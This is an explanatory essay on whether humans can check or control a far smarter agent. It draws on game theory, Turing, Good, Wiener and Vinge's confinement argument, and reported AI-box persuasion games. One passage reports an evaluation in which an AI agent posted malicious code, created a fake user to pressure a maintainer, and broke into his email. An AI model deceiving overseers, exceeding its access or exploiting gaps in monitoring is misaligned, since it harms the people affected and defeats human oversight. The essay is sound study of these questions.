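# Can humans outwit an agent much smarter than they are?

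## What it means to outwit a smarter agent

Game theorists have long asked whether a less intelligent party can deceive, check or control a much more intelligent one. The question is also central to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, said in Toronto that November that a human supervising a far more intelligent system is rather like a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

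Several people close to the technology think such systems could arrive soon. On 10 November 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Six days later, Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave an interview to Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, assuming no slowdown.

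### Intelligence, gaps and overseers

Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals across many different tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compared definitions by psychologists and other experts and settled on a similar one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition is meant to apply to machines as well as people, which rules out IQ scores because they only rank a person relative to other people. It also doesn't list faculties such as memory or language. An agent receives observations and rewards from its surroundings, acts, and is judged by the reward it collects.

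Legg and Hutter's definition refers to a "wide range" of environments, so an agent that does better overall need not do better in each one. They give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, and no amount of intelligence improves on it. If the coins are biased strongly enough, a more intelligent player can do better by keeping track of the results and switching its guess. A smarter agent therefore does better over enough tasks almost by definition, but we can't infer from this that it will do better at a particular one.

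A capability gap is how much more able one agent is than another on a stated measure. People often leave out the measure, which is a problem because a program can play chess far better than any human and be unable to play anything else.

An overseer is the party, human or machine, that tries to check, direct or stop another agent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into monitoring and intervening. To be able to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough causal influence to carry it out. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) sets a test that sounds stricter, requiring a human overseer to be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and to step in. Somebody who rubber-stamps automated outputs fails this test, even if every output needs their approval before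 release. Both definitions concern human overseers, but the one used here includes machines because researchers now often use one AI system to watch another.

To outwit an opponent is to beat it by deceiving it, foreseeing what it will do or arranging the situation, rather than by using greater force. These methods are sometimes hard to separate from force. For example, a jailer who locks the door before the prisoner wakes up has arranged the situation, but the door holds the prisoner because it is strong.

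### Winning, not being fooled, and keeping control

Arguments about smarter agents tend to conflate winning a contest against such an agent, not being fooled by it, and keeping control of it. A person can easily achieve some of these without the others. For example, someone who loses every game to a chess program on a laptop keeps control because they can still close the laptop, and they haven't been fooled.

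A person can also see exactly what is going on and have no control over it. Suppose a senior radiologist notices that a diagnostic system keeps missing bleeds on head scans, but has no authority to override it or take it out of use. Gaube and colleagues regard this as one of the worst outcomes of badly designed oversight, because it gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm" while everyone else believes a human is in charge.

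The reverse case, in which the overseer holds the power to act and the agent works on the overseer's judgement, is the one most people have in mind when they worry about clever machines. Christiano described an example in Toronto, Field reports. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and ran into the human who maintained the project. It then created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. The maintainer could refuse the code, and the false user was there to make refusal seem unreasonable. (The agent also broke into the maintainer's email, which is a more direct attack on control and needs no persuasion.)

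Keeping control of an agent does not always require outwitting it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) repeats a common division of control methods into capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do, using restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires. Motivational control shapes what the system wants. Only capability control sets the overseer against the agent. If motivational control worked perfectly, and everyone knew that it had, the overseer would not need to be clever. But an overseer who cannot tell whether the agent shares its goals has to avoid being fooled about that, which is again a contest of wits.

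So a result about one of these achievements doesn't apply to another without further argument. A person's defeat at chess, for example, is by itself evidence only about chess. A method for catching false statements helps an overseer avoid being fooled, but it gives control only if somebody can act on what it catches.

### Never, usually not, or not past some gap

The pessimistic claim also comes in different strengths, and evidence that sinks one version can leave another untouched.

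The strongest form of the claim that humans can't outwit a smarter agent is that a less capable party can never hold the advantage over a more capable one. A single counterexample would refute this, and tic-tac-toe provides a simple one, because a child who has learned the right replies cannot lose to anybody. A LessWrong reference page, *strong uncontainability*, accepts that this is true against any agent we can imagine, provided the game is purely formal and there is no real opponent to manipulate.

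Among serious writers, Yampolskiy comes closest to the strong version. He concludes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and that the best available outcome is AI that is safer without being fully safe. But he concedes that a fixed noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable, and he confines his analysis to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Because his claim is about permanent control, an overseer who has kept control for ten years has not refuted it. He also counts any remaining chance of failure as a failure to be "fully" safe, arguing that partial safety is no safety when human extinction is at stake. Someone who would accept a 99% chance of keeping control could agree with his conclusion and still think oversight well worth attempting.

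Some well-known pessimists avoid the word "never". Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warning against declaring safe AI impossible, since that is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) wrote up in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align a superintelligence (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). That leaves open whether better institutions could. His opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, still strongly disagreed.

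A weaker version holds that the less capable party usually cannot keep the advantage. Hinton made a claim of this kind in Toronto when he said, as Field also reports, that nature offers few cases of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. A single counterexample doesn't refute this version, because it allows for exceptions. Evidence against it would have to show that the less capable side often succeeds, using cases that nobody picked for their outcome, and such evidence is hard to gather. Examples may be few because the less intelligent side nearly always fails, or because such pairs seldom meet in circumstances where that side has anything to gain from control. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting failures as well as successes. The count also depends on which cases resemble an AI system and its overseer closely enough to include, and the most disputed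 case is that of parents and babies.

The version that matters most for AI is that the less capable party cannot keep the advantage once the gap passes some size. *Strong uncontainability* illustrates this with a person from the 10th century who has to guess how people of the 20th will cool their houses. This person understands the problem and may offer decent ideas, such as diverting a stream through the living room, but could not come up with air conditioning. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Both groups are the same species, and the gap between them is one of accumulated knowledge.

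The observer in this example cannot foresee the method or evaluate the plan, but once in the finished room they can tell that it is cool. People who cannot predict what a smarter agent will do may therefore still be able to check some of what it has done. They could miss a harmful side effect, such as the machine leaking a poison they had never heard of. The same page gives a reason to doubt that the smarter agent's advantage grows without limit in every field. Chemistry is well enough understood that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Where people know the rules that thoroughly, a larger gap in intelligence may give the agent no further advantage. It is much more doubtful that people know human psychology anywhere near that thoroughly.

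An overseer's success across a small gap in ability is no evidence against a threshold beyond which oversight fails. Better evidence would be a success rate that levels off above zero as the gap widens, or a guarantee that holds no matter how capable the opponent is. If pessimists don't specify the threshold in advance, they can always place it just above the largest gap tested, and no experiment could count against their claim.

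### Putting a number on the gap

Chess has a standard way to measure how far apart two players are. Each has an Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, which goes up when the player scores better than expected and down when the player scores worse. The difference between two ratings gives the share of the points each player should expect. For the weaker side,

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

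where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, and p is the average score per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. With no gap, p is one half. With a gap of 200 the exponent is ½, ten to the power ½ is about 3.16, and 1/4.16 comes to 24%. A gap of 400 makes the exponent 1 and p = 1/11, or 9%. A gap of 800 makes it 2, and p = 1/101, about 1%.

Each further 400 points of Elo rating gap multiplies the stronger side's odds by ten, so using the formula assumes that the weaker side's share shrinks smoothly and never reaches zero, however large the gap. The 400 is a convention. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and Elo wanted a one-class gap to mean about 75% for the stronger side. Dividing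 the gap by 400, twice the width of a class, gives 76%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI overseers and the AI systems trying to get past them.

Even within chess, the Elo formula errs in opposite directions for people and programs. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or higher and found that much weaker players do better than it predicts. For a player rated 2,400 with the white pieces against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872, the formula predicts a score of about 6%. Berg's correction, part of which is the benefit of moving first, raises that to about 15%, though he cautions that Carlsen is at the extreme end of the data. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2,900, the weaker program did worse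 than the formula predicts. Neither set of games pits people against programs, so it is unclear which correction a human overseer should expect. The difference between a person's rating and a program's is also unreliable, because a rating only has meaning within the pool of players who earned it.

An expected score is also different from a chance of winning. An expected score of 9% can mean nine wins in a hundred games, or eighteen draws and no wins, and a draw may be useless to an overseer. Even with the same rating gap, the overseer's chance of success depends on how many contests there are and how many it has to win. Suppose an overseer has a 9% chance of catching an agent on each of ten independent attempts. If one catch is enough, the overseer succeeds about 61% of the time. If it has to catch the agent all ten times, its chance is about one in 29 billion.

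The formula doesn't account for unequal starting positions. In Berg's human games, just moving first is worth about 35 points, and an extra rook is a far larger advantage. In oversight, the two sides rarely start out equal. The overseer may decide which tools the agent can use and when it runs, while the agent may work far faster than anyone can read.

The two sides may also have unequal information. Even in chess, where both players see the whole board, Berg notes that preparing against an opponent's favourite openings can change the result dramatically. An overseer may see an agent's action without its reasons, and the agent may not know whether its task is real or a test.

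A chess rating also measures only play within the rules. *real is rich*, an Alignment Forum entry, lists other ways to win a real game, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, switching the pieces while they look away, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. According to the entry, almost every real-world problem is open-ended in this way, because most things are entangled with many others. A more intelligent agent will presumably find more of these moves, but the weaker player can use them too, and an overseer who controls the setting has a few available from the start.

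## 1928 to 1993: what game theory says cleverness can and cannot win

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a penny if the sides match and loses a penny if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one player wins, the other loses. It looks like a pure contest of foresight, since a matcher who could always predict the other player would win every round.

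The other player can make foresight useless by tossing the coin and showing whatever comes up. The matcher then wins half the rounds on average, whichever side she shows. Even if she is far cleverer than her opponent and knows that he is tossing a coin, she has no pattern to find. If he shows heads 60% of the time instead, a matcher who notices can show heads every round. She then wins about 60 rounds in every hundred and loses 40, a profit of 0.2 pennies a round.

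The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of moves has a safe way to play, like the coin toss. Kuhn and Tucker (1958), in *John von Neumann’s work in the theory of games and mathematical economics*, trace the result to his German paper on the theory of parlour games. Émile Borel, who had studied such games earlier in the decade, had conjectured that no general solution existed. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves, and E(x, y) the first player's average winnings. Then

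max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y) = v

The left side is the most the first player can be sure of when the opponent knows her probabilities and replies as well as possible. The middle is the least the opponent can hold her to when she knows his probabilities and replies as well as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, both equal v, the minimax value. A player who uses the right probabilities therefore loses nothing by revealing them.

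The minimax value can still be a bad result. Suppose an agent hides a faulty file in one of three folders, and an overseer has time to open only one. By picking a folder at random, the overseer can catch the file a third of the time, however clever the agent is. But if the agent also chooses at random, it escapes two thirds of the time. The overseer could then improve its odds with time to open a second folder, but not with more intelligence.

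Playing safe also limits what a player can win. Someone who tosses a fair coin only breaks even against a fool who always shows heads. To win more, a player has to choose moves that exploit a particular opponent's likely mistakes, which is called opponent modelling and is also used in chess. But this means giving up the safe probabilities, and a cleverer opponent may have shown heads ten times in a row to lure the player into doing so.

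Von Neumann's guarantee holds only if the players know all the possible moves and the payoffs stay fixed. If the matcher could get the rules changed so that she never lost money by showing tails, she could win an average of half a penny a round from a player still tossing a fair coin. That player's choices must also be truly random and stay hidden until both players have moved, since a matcher who glimpses the coin wins every time. Von Neumann proved that a safe strategy exists, but a weaker player may not be able to find it. Chess has a minimax value too, but nobody knows how to play it perfectly.

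### Solved games

In a solved game, people know the best play completely, so more intelligence gives a player no further advantage. Tic-tac-toe is the most familiar example, and a well-taught child cannot lose at it. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. The game is a draw when both sides play their best, so the child can't force a win either.

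Counting-to-21, which researchers have lately given to language models, does give one side a forced win. Two players start from zero and take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the total, and whoever says 21 wins. Working backwards solves the game. A player who says 16 can win, because the opponent must then say 17, 18, 19 or 20, each of which is within 4 of 21. In the same way, a player who says 11 can reach 16 next turn, and a player who says 6 can reach 11. The winning totals are therefore 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, which are five apart because a player can always top up the opponent's 1, 2, 3 or 4 to make 5.

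A child who knows these totals and moves first says 1. If the opponent adds 3 to make 4, the child adds 2 and says 6. If the opponent then adds 4 to make 10, the child adds 1 and says 11, and so on to 21. The child wins on their fifth turn against any opponent that keeps to the rules.

If the opponent moves first and knows the totals, the child will lose no matter what they learn. An opponent who opens with 2, 3 or 4 lets the child say 6 and take the winning position. When both players know the solution, the result depends entirely on who starts, so an overseer who can choose the starting position has more to gain from that choice than from being clever.

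Even a game with a great many positions can have a simple solution. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and in the usual mathematical version whoever takes the last object wins. Charles Bouton of Harvard published a complete theory of it in 1901. A player writes each heap's size in binary, one above the other, and tries to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, where only the middle column is odd, so the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3. Any reply makes some column odd again, and the player can always repair it. This takes a pencil and some care but no looking ahead. (A modified Nim was the game on which Engels and colleagues first checked their model of AI oversight.)

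### Chicken and commitment

In these games one side can gain only at the other's expense. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that most real conflicts are different, because both sides also want to avoid some outcome, such as a war or a long strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), he argued that greater intelligence, skill in debate and physical strength are "by no means universal advantages in bargaining situations", and can even be handicaps. For example, a threat of mutual destruction is useless against somebody who can't understand it. A man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

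These examples rely on a tactic that Schelling calls commitment, which means visibly and irreversibly binding one's own future choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets the lower price by making his own position worse in a way the seller can see.

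The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In the table, the simple player's payoff comes first.

| | Clever player swerves | Clever player drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple player swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Simple player drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Without commitment, the players can reach an equilibrium in which each drives on 10% of the time. A player who drives on then gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, and a player who swerves gets 0.1 × −1 = −0.1, so neither has a reason to change. Now suppose, as in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), that the simple player speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the clever player sees it. She gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she drives on, so she swerves and the simple player gets 1. If these are her only options, greater intelligence would only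 help her see sooner that she has to swerve.

The same tactic fails in matching pennies, where a player who visibly commits to heads loses every round. Commitment can help in Chicken because both drivers want to avoid the crash.

The clever player can commit too, and may do so first. Schelling himself says the buyer wins only if the seller doesn't first make a binding demand for $19,000. Nothing in his argument implies that the simpler player will commit first, and the more intelligent player will presumably see the need to commit sooner. If both drivers commit before either notices the other's commitment, they crash. If r is the chance that the other driver has already committed, the average payoff is 1 − 11r for committing and −r for swerving, so committing is better only when r is below 10%.

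The clever player can also undo a commitment. Schelling's seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, pointing out that otherwise he will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that buying them all off costs too much. The clever player may also argue that the commitment doesn't apply to the present case. Or she can make herself unreachable so that she never learns of the threat, though Schelling warns that she must do this before the other side commits itself.

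The advantage goes to whoever has visibly lost the power to back down, and a clever player can arrange that as well as a simple one. A simple player may find it easier to look stubborn, but the opportunity to commit depends mostly on laws, institutions and timing. Some arrangements protect the weaker side without any race to commit, such as Schelling's example of the secret ballot. There is little point in bribing or threatening voters who cannot prove how they voted. By the same logic, an AI system would gain little from persuading officials if none of them could waive a shutdown rule, provided it could not tamper with the rule itself.

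### How much larger the cleverer machine must be

A fair coin protects a player who can toss it every round. A machine that follows a fixed program can't do that, and a more powerful opponent might learn the program. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) worked out how much more powerful the opponent has to be. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the working paper in 1993. Its players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the current state together with the opponent's move determines the next state. A two-state machine might show heads until its opponent first shows tails, then show tails forever. Each player may choose its machine at random, but the machine can't make random choices once play begins. The score is the average per round over endless play.

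Suppose the smaller machine has n states and the larger has Q(n). Ben-Porath proved that if log Q(n)/n goes to zero as n grows, the average result approaches the minimax value of a single round. A larger machine with n² states, or even n¹⁰⁰, therefore gains almost nothing once n is large enough. It has to be exponentially larger to gain a lasting advantage.

The smaller player can defend itself by drawing n random moves at the start and repeating them forever. The larger machine's play over any n rounds depends on those moves and on its state when the rounds begin. For any one starting state, the chance that the machine does noticeably better than the minimax value shrinks exponentially with n. If the machine has fewer than exponentially many states, it is unlikely that any of them would let it do noticeably better.

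Ben-Porath also proved that a large enough machine wins as much as if it saw every move in advance, which in matching pennies means a penny a round. His estimate of "large enough" grew slightly faster than exponentially with the size of the opponent's machine. Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, lowered this to an ordinary exponential. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) call the two players "smart" and "much smarter", and put the threshold for near-perfect prediction in matching pennies at about 2^k states against a machine with k. A machine with about 1.999^k states already wins almost every round, so there is no sudden jump at the threshold. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, studied the same game under another name and found that a single machine of roughly 2^n states can beat every n-state machine in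 all but finitely many rounds.

The weaker side is less safe than these numbers make it seem, because the number of states is a misleading measure of a machine's size. A machine with 100 bits of memory can be in 2^100 states, which is more than a million trillion trillion, but 100 bits is only about what a computer uses to store a twelve-letter word. It is also exactly enough to record 100 coin tosses and play them back. A player who keeps repeating a sequence is in danger from any opponent able to remember it, and almost any computer could remember 100 moves.

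The weaker side can't count on the process being slow, either. Neyman and Spencer cite an earlier result that a sufficiently large machine needs a number of rounds that grows only somewhat faster than k log k. The larger machine in Neyman's proof can take exponentially many rounds because it guesses at random until something fits. Ben-Porath's model also favors the weaker side by assuming that each player can consider every machine up to its size limit. It leaves out how hard it is to find a good one, and a weaker player might never think of the random sequence.

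### Running short of randomness

Ben-Porath's smaller player is vulnerable because it stops tossing coins after the start. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) calculated how much a player can lose by having too few random bits. Playing n rounds safely takes n random bits, one for each toss. If a player has only (1 − γ)n bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ per round on average. With 80 random bits for 100 rounds, γ is 0.2, the same loss per round as from showing heads 60% of the time.

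The opponent in their proof knows the player's program but not the random bits. It lists every sequence of moves the bits could produce, crosses out those that don't fit the play so far, and bets each round on the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences. When nearly all of them agree, the opponent will probably win the round. When they are evenly split, the opponent can't predict the move, but it can cross out half the list after seeing it.

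In the example the list has 2^80 entries, and a computer reading a billion a second would need about 38 million years to go through it once. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also considered opponents restricted to efficient computation, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. How well a player can do against these opponents with little randomness depends on whether one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, a player can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can distinguish from coin tosses, and the opponent's winnings are negligible. If they don't, an efficient opponent can predict such sequences better than chance. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

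In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), Hubáček, Naor and Ullman extended these results to every two-player zero-sum game in which safe play requires randomness. To play safely against an opponent with unlimited computing power, a player needs random bits in proportion to the number of rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, even an opponent limited to efficient computation can exploit a player with fewer bits, by reconstructing those bits from the play so far and choosing the best reply. Hubáček and colleagues prove only that the opponent's gain is more than negligible, and leave open how large it can be.

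They also found that players can need almost no randomness outside zero-sum games. If each player does better in some equilibrium than the worst the others can force on them, a fixed number of random bits can be enough however long the game lasts. The players can settle into a pattern that suits them all and punish anyone who departs from it, so being predictable doesn't hurt them.

In a zero-sum game, more computing power helps a player predict an opponent who is short of randomness, though the prediction may take more computation than anyone could carry out. Extra computing power doesn't help against fresh coin tosses, so a weaker party should use a real coin or a good random-number generator. People are bad at making up random sequences, as Hubáček and colleagues point out, so an overseer who decides by instinct which transactions to audit may be giving a more capable agent a pattern to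 learn.

### Moves that are not on the list

All of these proofs start from a complete list of what each player can do. Schelling's house sale is a small example of what happens when the list is incomplete. The buyer thought the seller could only accept or refuse, but the seller went to talk to the third party.

An overseer who overlooks one of the agent's possible moves can do the mathematics correctly and still have no guarantee of catching it. In the game with three folders, opening one at random catches the faulty file a third of the time. If the agent puts the file in a fourth folder that the overseer doesn't know about, the overseer never catches it. If the overseer had known about the fourth folder, opening one of the four at random would have caught the file a quarter of the time.

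## 1951 to 2015: the case that a smarter machine cannot be outwitted

People who program machines don't always know what the machines will do. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) uses surviving transcripts to summarise talks that five British computer pioneers gave on BBC radio in May and June 1951. Three of them discussed a remark by the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree accepted it. Max Newman had doubts, because even a program of moderate length can become so complicated that its writer cannot predict how the calculation will go. Alan Turing rejected it because, although a machine does only what we order it to do, we may give the order without knowing the consequences.

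Turing also considered machines that think more intelligently than people. He allowed that we might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though we would still feel humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another talk from about the same time, he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He didn't explain how people would recognise the strategic moments, which is the hard part if the machine is cleverer than they are.

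The statistician I. J. Good had broken codes with Turing during the war. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that later writers often drop this condition. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, which says human survival depends on building the machine early. The docility condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because people who need a machine's advice on controlling it probably can't check that advice, so they would have to know the machine was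 docile before they asked.

### Wiener on slaves, speed and admirals

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a much fuller case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slaveholder, who wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also subservient, although "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have controlled what their masters did.

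He gives no examples, so this is a guess about history. Even if it is right, a master could still sell a slave who steered his decisions. That kind of influence is more than an overseer would want an AI system to have, but much less than a takeover. The contradiction also depends on the slave wanting something different from his master, since otherwise the slave's intelligence would be no threat.

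Wiener's argument about speed applies even to a machine that wants nothing. He accepted that we may eventually be able to understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if they know how to brake. In another of his examples, a factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

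Wiener therefore thinks the power to stop a machine is not enough. He compares the overseer to a patient with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their body. Similarly, we may learn when to switch a machine off only after it is too late. This answers Turing's suggestion about the power switch, and it applies to stupid machines as well as clever ones.

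An overseer who is slower than the machine can make it wait. The bottle factory could stop at the end of each month until the owner has checked the stock and approved another run. The factory would lose some production, and the pause works only if the owner can tell from the stock figures that something is wrong. That is easy with bottles, but if the owner doesn't understand the machine's work, extra time alone won't enable them to spot a problem.

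Wiener also asked how far von Neumann's game theory applies to real conflicts. It works for tic-tac-toe, he wrote, because each player can consider every possibility and prepare a defence. Chess, checkers, war and business have no such complete theory. (Computers did solve checkers in 2007, but the solution is far too large for anyone to memorise.) In these contests, good players rely on knowing their opponents' limits. Nelson judged from earlier battles that the continental navies were inexperienced, and took risks that would have been reckless against an equal. Wiener argued that if Nelson had assumed the enemy would always find the best reply, he would have faced a long war and possibly lost it. Napoleon likewise exploited the rigidity of the Austrian commander Wurmser.

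This is opponent modelling, and it gives the weaker side some hope, since a smarter opponent may still have habits that the weaker side can learn. But the smarter side can do it too. Wiener described how some checkers programs were already learning from records of their games. The simplest programs gave fixed weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces, so they played rigidly and a person could find tricks that beat them. A learning program stopped from time to time to work out which weights best fitted the games it had won, and tricks that used to beat it might then fail. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

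Wiener did not think machines had overtaken people yet. Checkers programs were still clumsy in the endgame because most of them used the same strategy throughout, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level of thinking for a long time. In October 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) put the question to readers of *Fortune*. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but called it "essentially intellectual laziness". On that view, people could avoid the danger by working harder to understand their machines.

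Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known checkers program, had disagreed with Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article there. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. If so, the machine won't scheme against its owner as the Greek slave might. But the bottle factory follows its programmer's instructions exactly, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Wiener's remedy was to make sure that the purpose we give a machine is the one we really want, because we may be unable to interfere once it has started.

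### Vinge on locking up a faster mind

An overseer who can't follow what a machine is doing could confine it and let out only its results. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people could confine superhuman machines this way and examine their results before using them. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked the reader to imagine being locked at home, with only limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

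At that speed, the prisoner gets a million days of thought, or about 2,700 years, for each day that passes outside. If a guard leaves for an hour, the prisoner has 114 years to plan for the guard's return. Vinge chose the ratio as an example, but it was not far-fetched. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already predicted electronic components that would run "some million times as fast as a neuron".

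The prisoner gains time to think but no extra information from outside. If the guard takes ten seconds to read a message and reply, the prisoner waits almost four months for each answer. They can have at most 2,880 such exchanges in an eight-hour shift, no more than a prisoner of ordinary speed could have. Thousands of years help greatly with planning a conversation or looking for a flaw in a known lock, but not with predicting a fair coin or opening a lock the prisoner has never seen and can't test.

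An overseer who owns the hardware can also limit how long the machine runs. If the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, the overseer would have to stop it after 3.6 milliseconds to limit it to an hour's worth of human thought per question. That would remove most of the advantage of its speed, and with it most of the reason for building the machine. Vinge expected competition to defeat a similar precaution, building rules into the machine's mind, because any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and people would want the more able one. This objection is about what people would choose to build, so it could be right even if confinement works.

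Vinge distinguished a fast mind from a better one. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-level mind running at high speed, like the imagined prisoner. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, though he admitted it was hard to say what it would be like. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

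The distinction matters for oversight because a person with enough time could follow any thought of a fast human-level mind. An overseer might record one second of such a mind's activity, containing about eleven and a half days of thinking, and spend years checking it. With a strongly superhuman mind, the overseer might never understand the record, just as the dog would not understand a bank statement however long it looked. So Vinge's argument from speed covers the easier case, and he gave no comparable argument about what a better mind could do in a box.

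### The AI-box games

Vinge's prisoner might also get out by persuading a guard. Yudkowsky often met people who were sure that nothing a machine typed could make them release it, and in 2002 he offered to test them. In his game, one person plays an AI in a sealed computer and the other plays the gatekeeper. They type to each other for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out.

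The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the first two games forbid the AI player to offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count as a release. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. Other rules help the AI player, who decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary machine. It also helps that the only gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI and may not consult anyone. Both players keep the conversation secret and report only the outcome.

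Yudkowsky played the AI in both of the 2002 games, against Nathan Russell for $10 and David McFadzean for $20, and both let him out. He later played three more games against people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. According to his essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, on Read the Sequences, he won the first and lost the next two. He then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose.

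A player called Tuxedage took up the game about a decade later. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses, but this includes games as the gatekeeper. As the AI, Tuxedage won one game out of four. Both sides were overconfident in the last two games. The gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 2% and less than 1%, while Tuxedage put them at 90% and 85%. Tuxedage lost both, but both gatekeepers then said they had come close to giving in. Tuxedage had agreed to let one of them decide the facts of the imaginary world, and that gatekeeper believed he would have lost under the usual rules.

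*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game, in which Datawitch gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. Datawitch had expected to win easily and had not prepared. Together, the three AI players won five games out of ten. Even if these ten games were a random sample, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

The reported games are not a random sample, because people are more likely to write about surprising results. One reader told Datawitch they had won as the gatekeeper but never reported it because everyone would expect that result. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage says that gatekeepers should win by default. In the discussion, Tuxedage knew of only three AI players who had ever won, out of many games. The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky at first accepted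 only people who recommended boxing AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded to let it out, and most of the others came from a community already worried about superintelligence.

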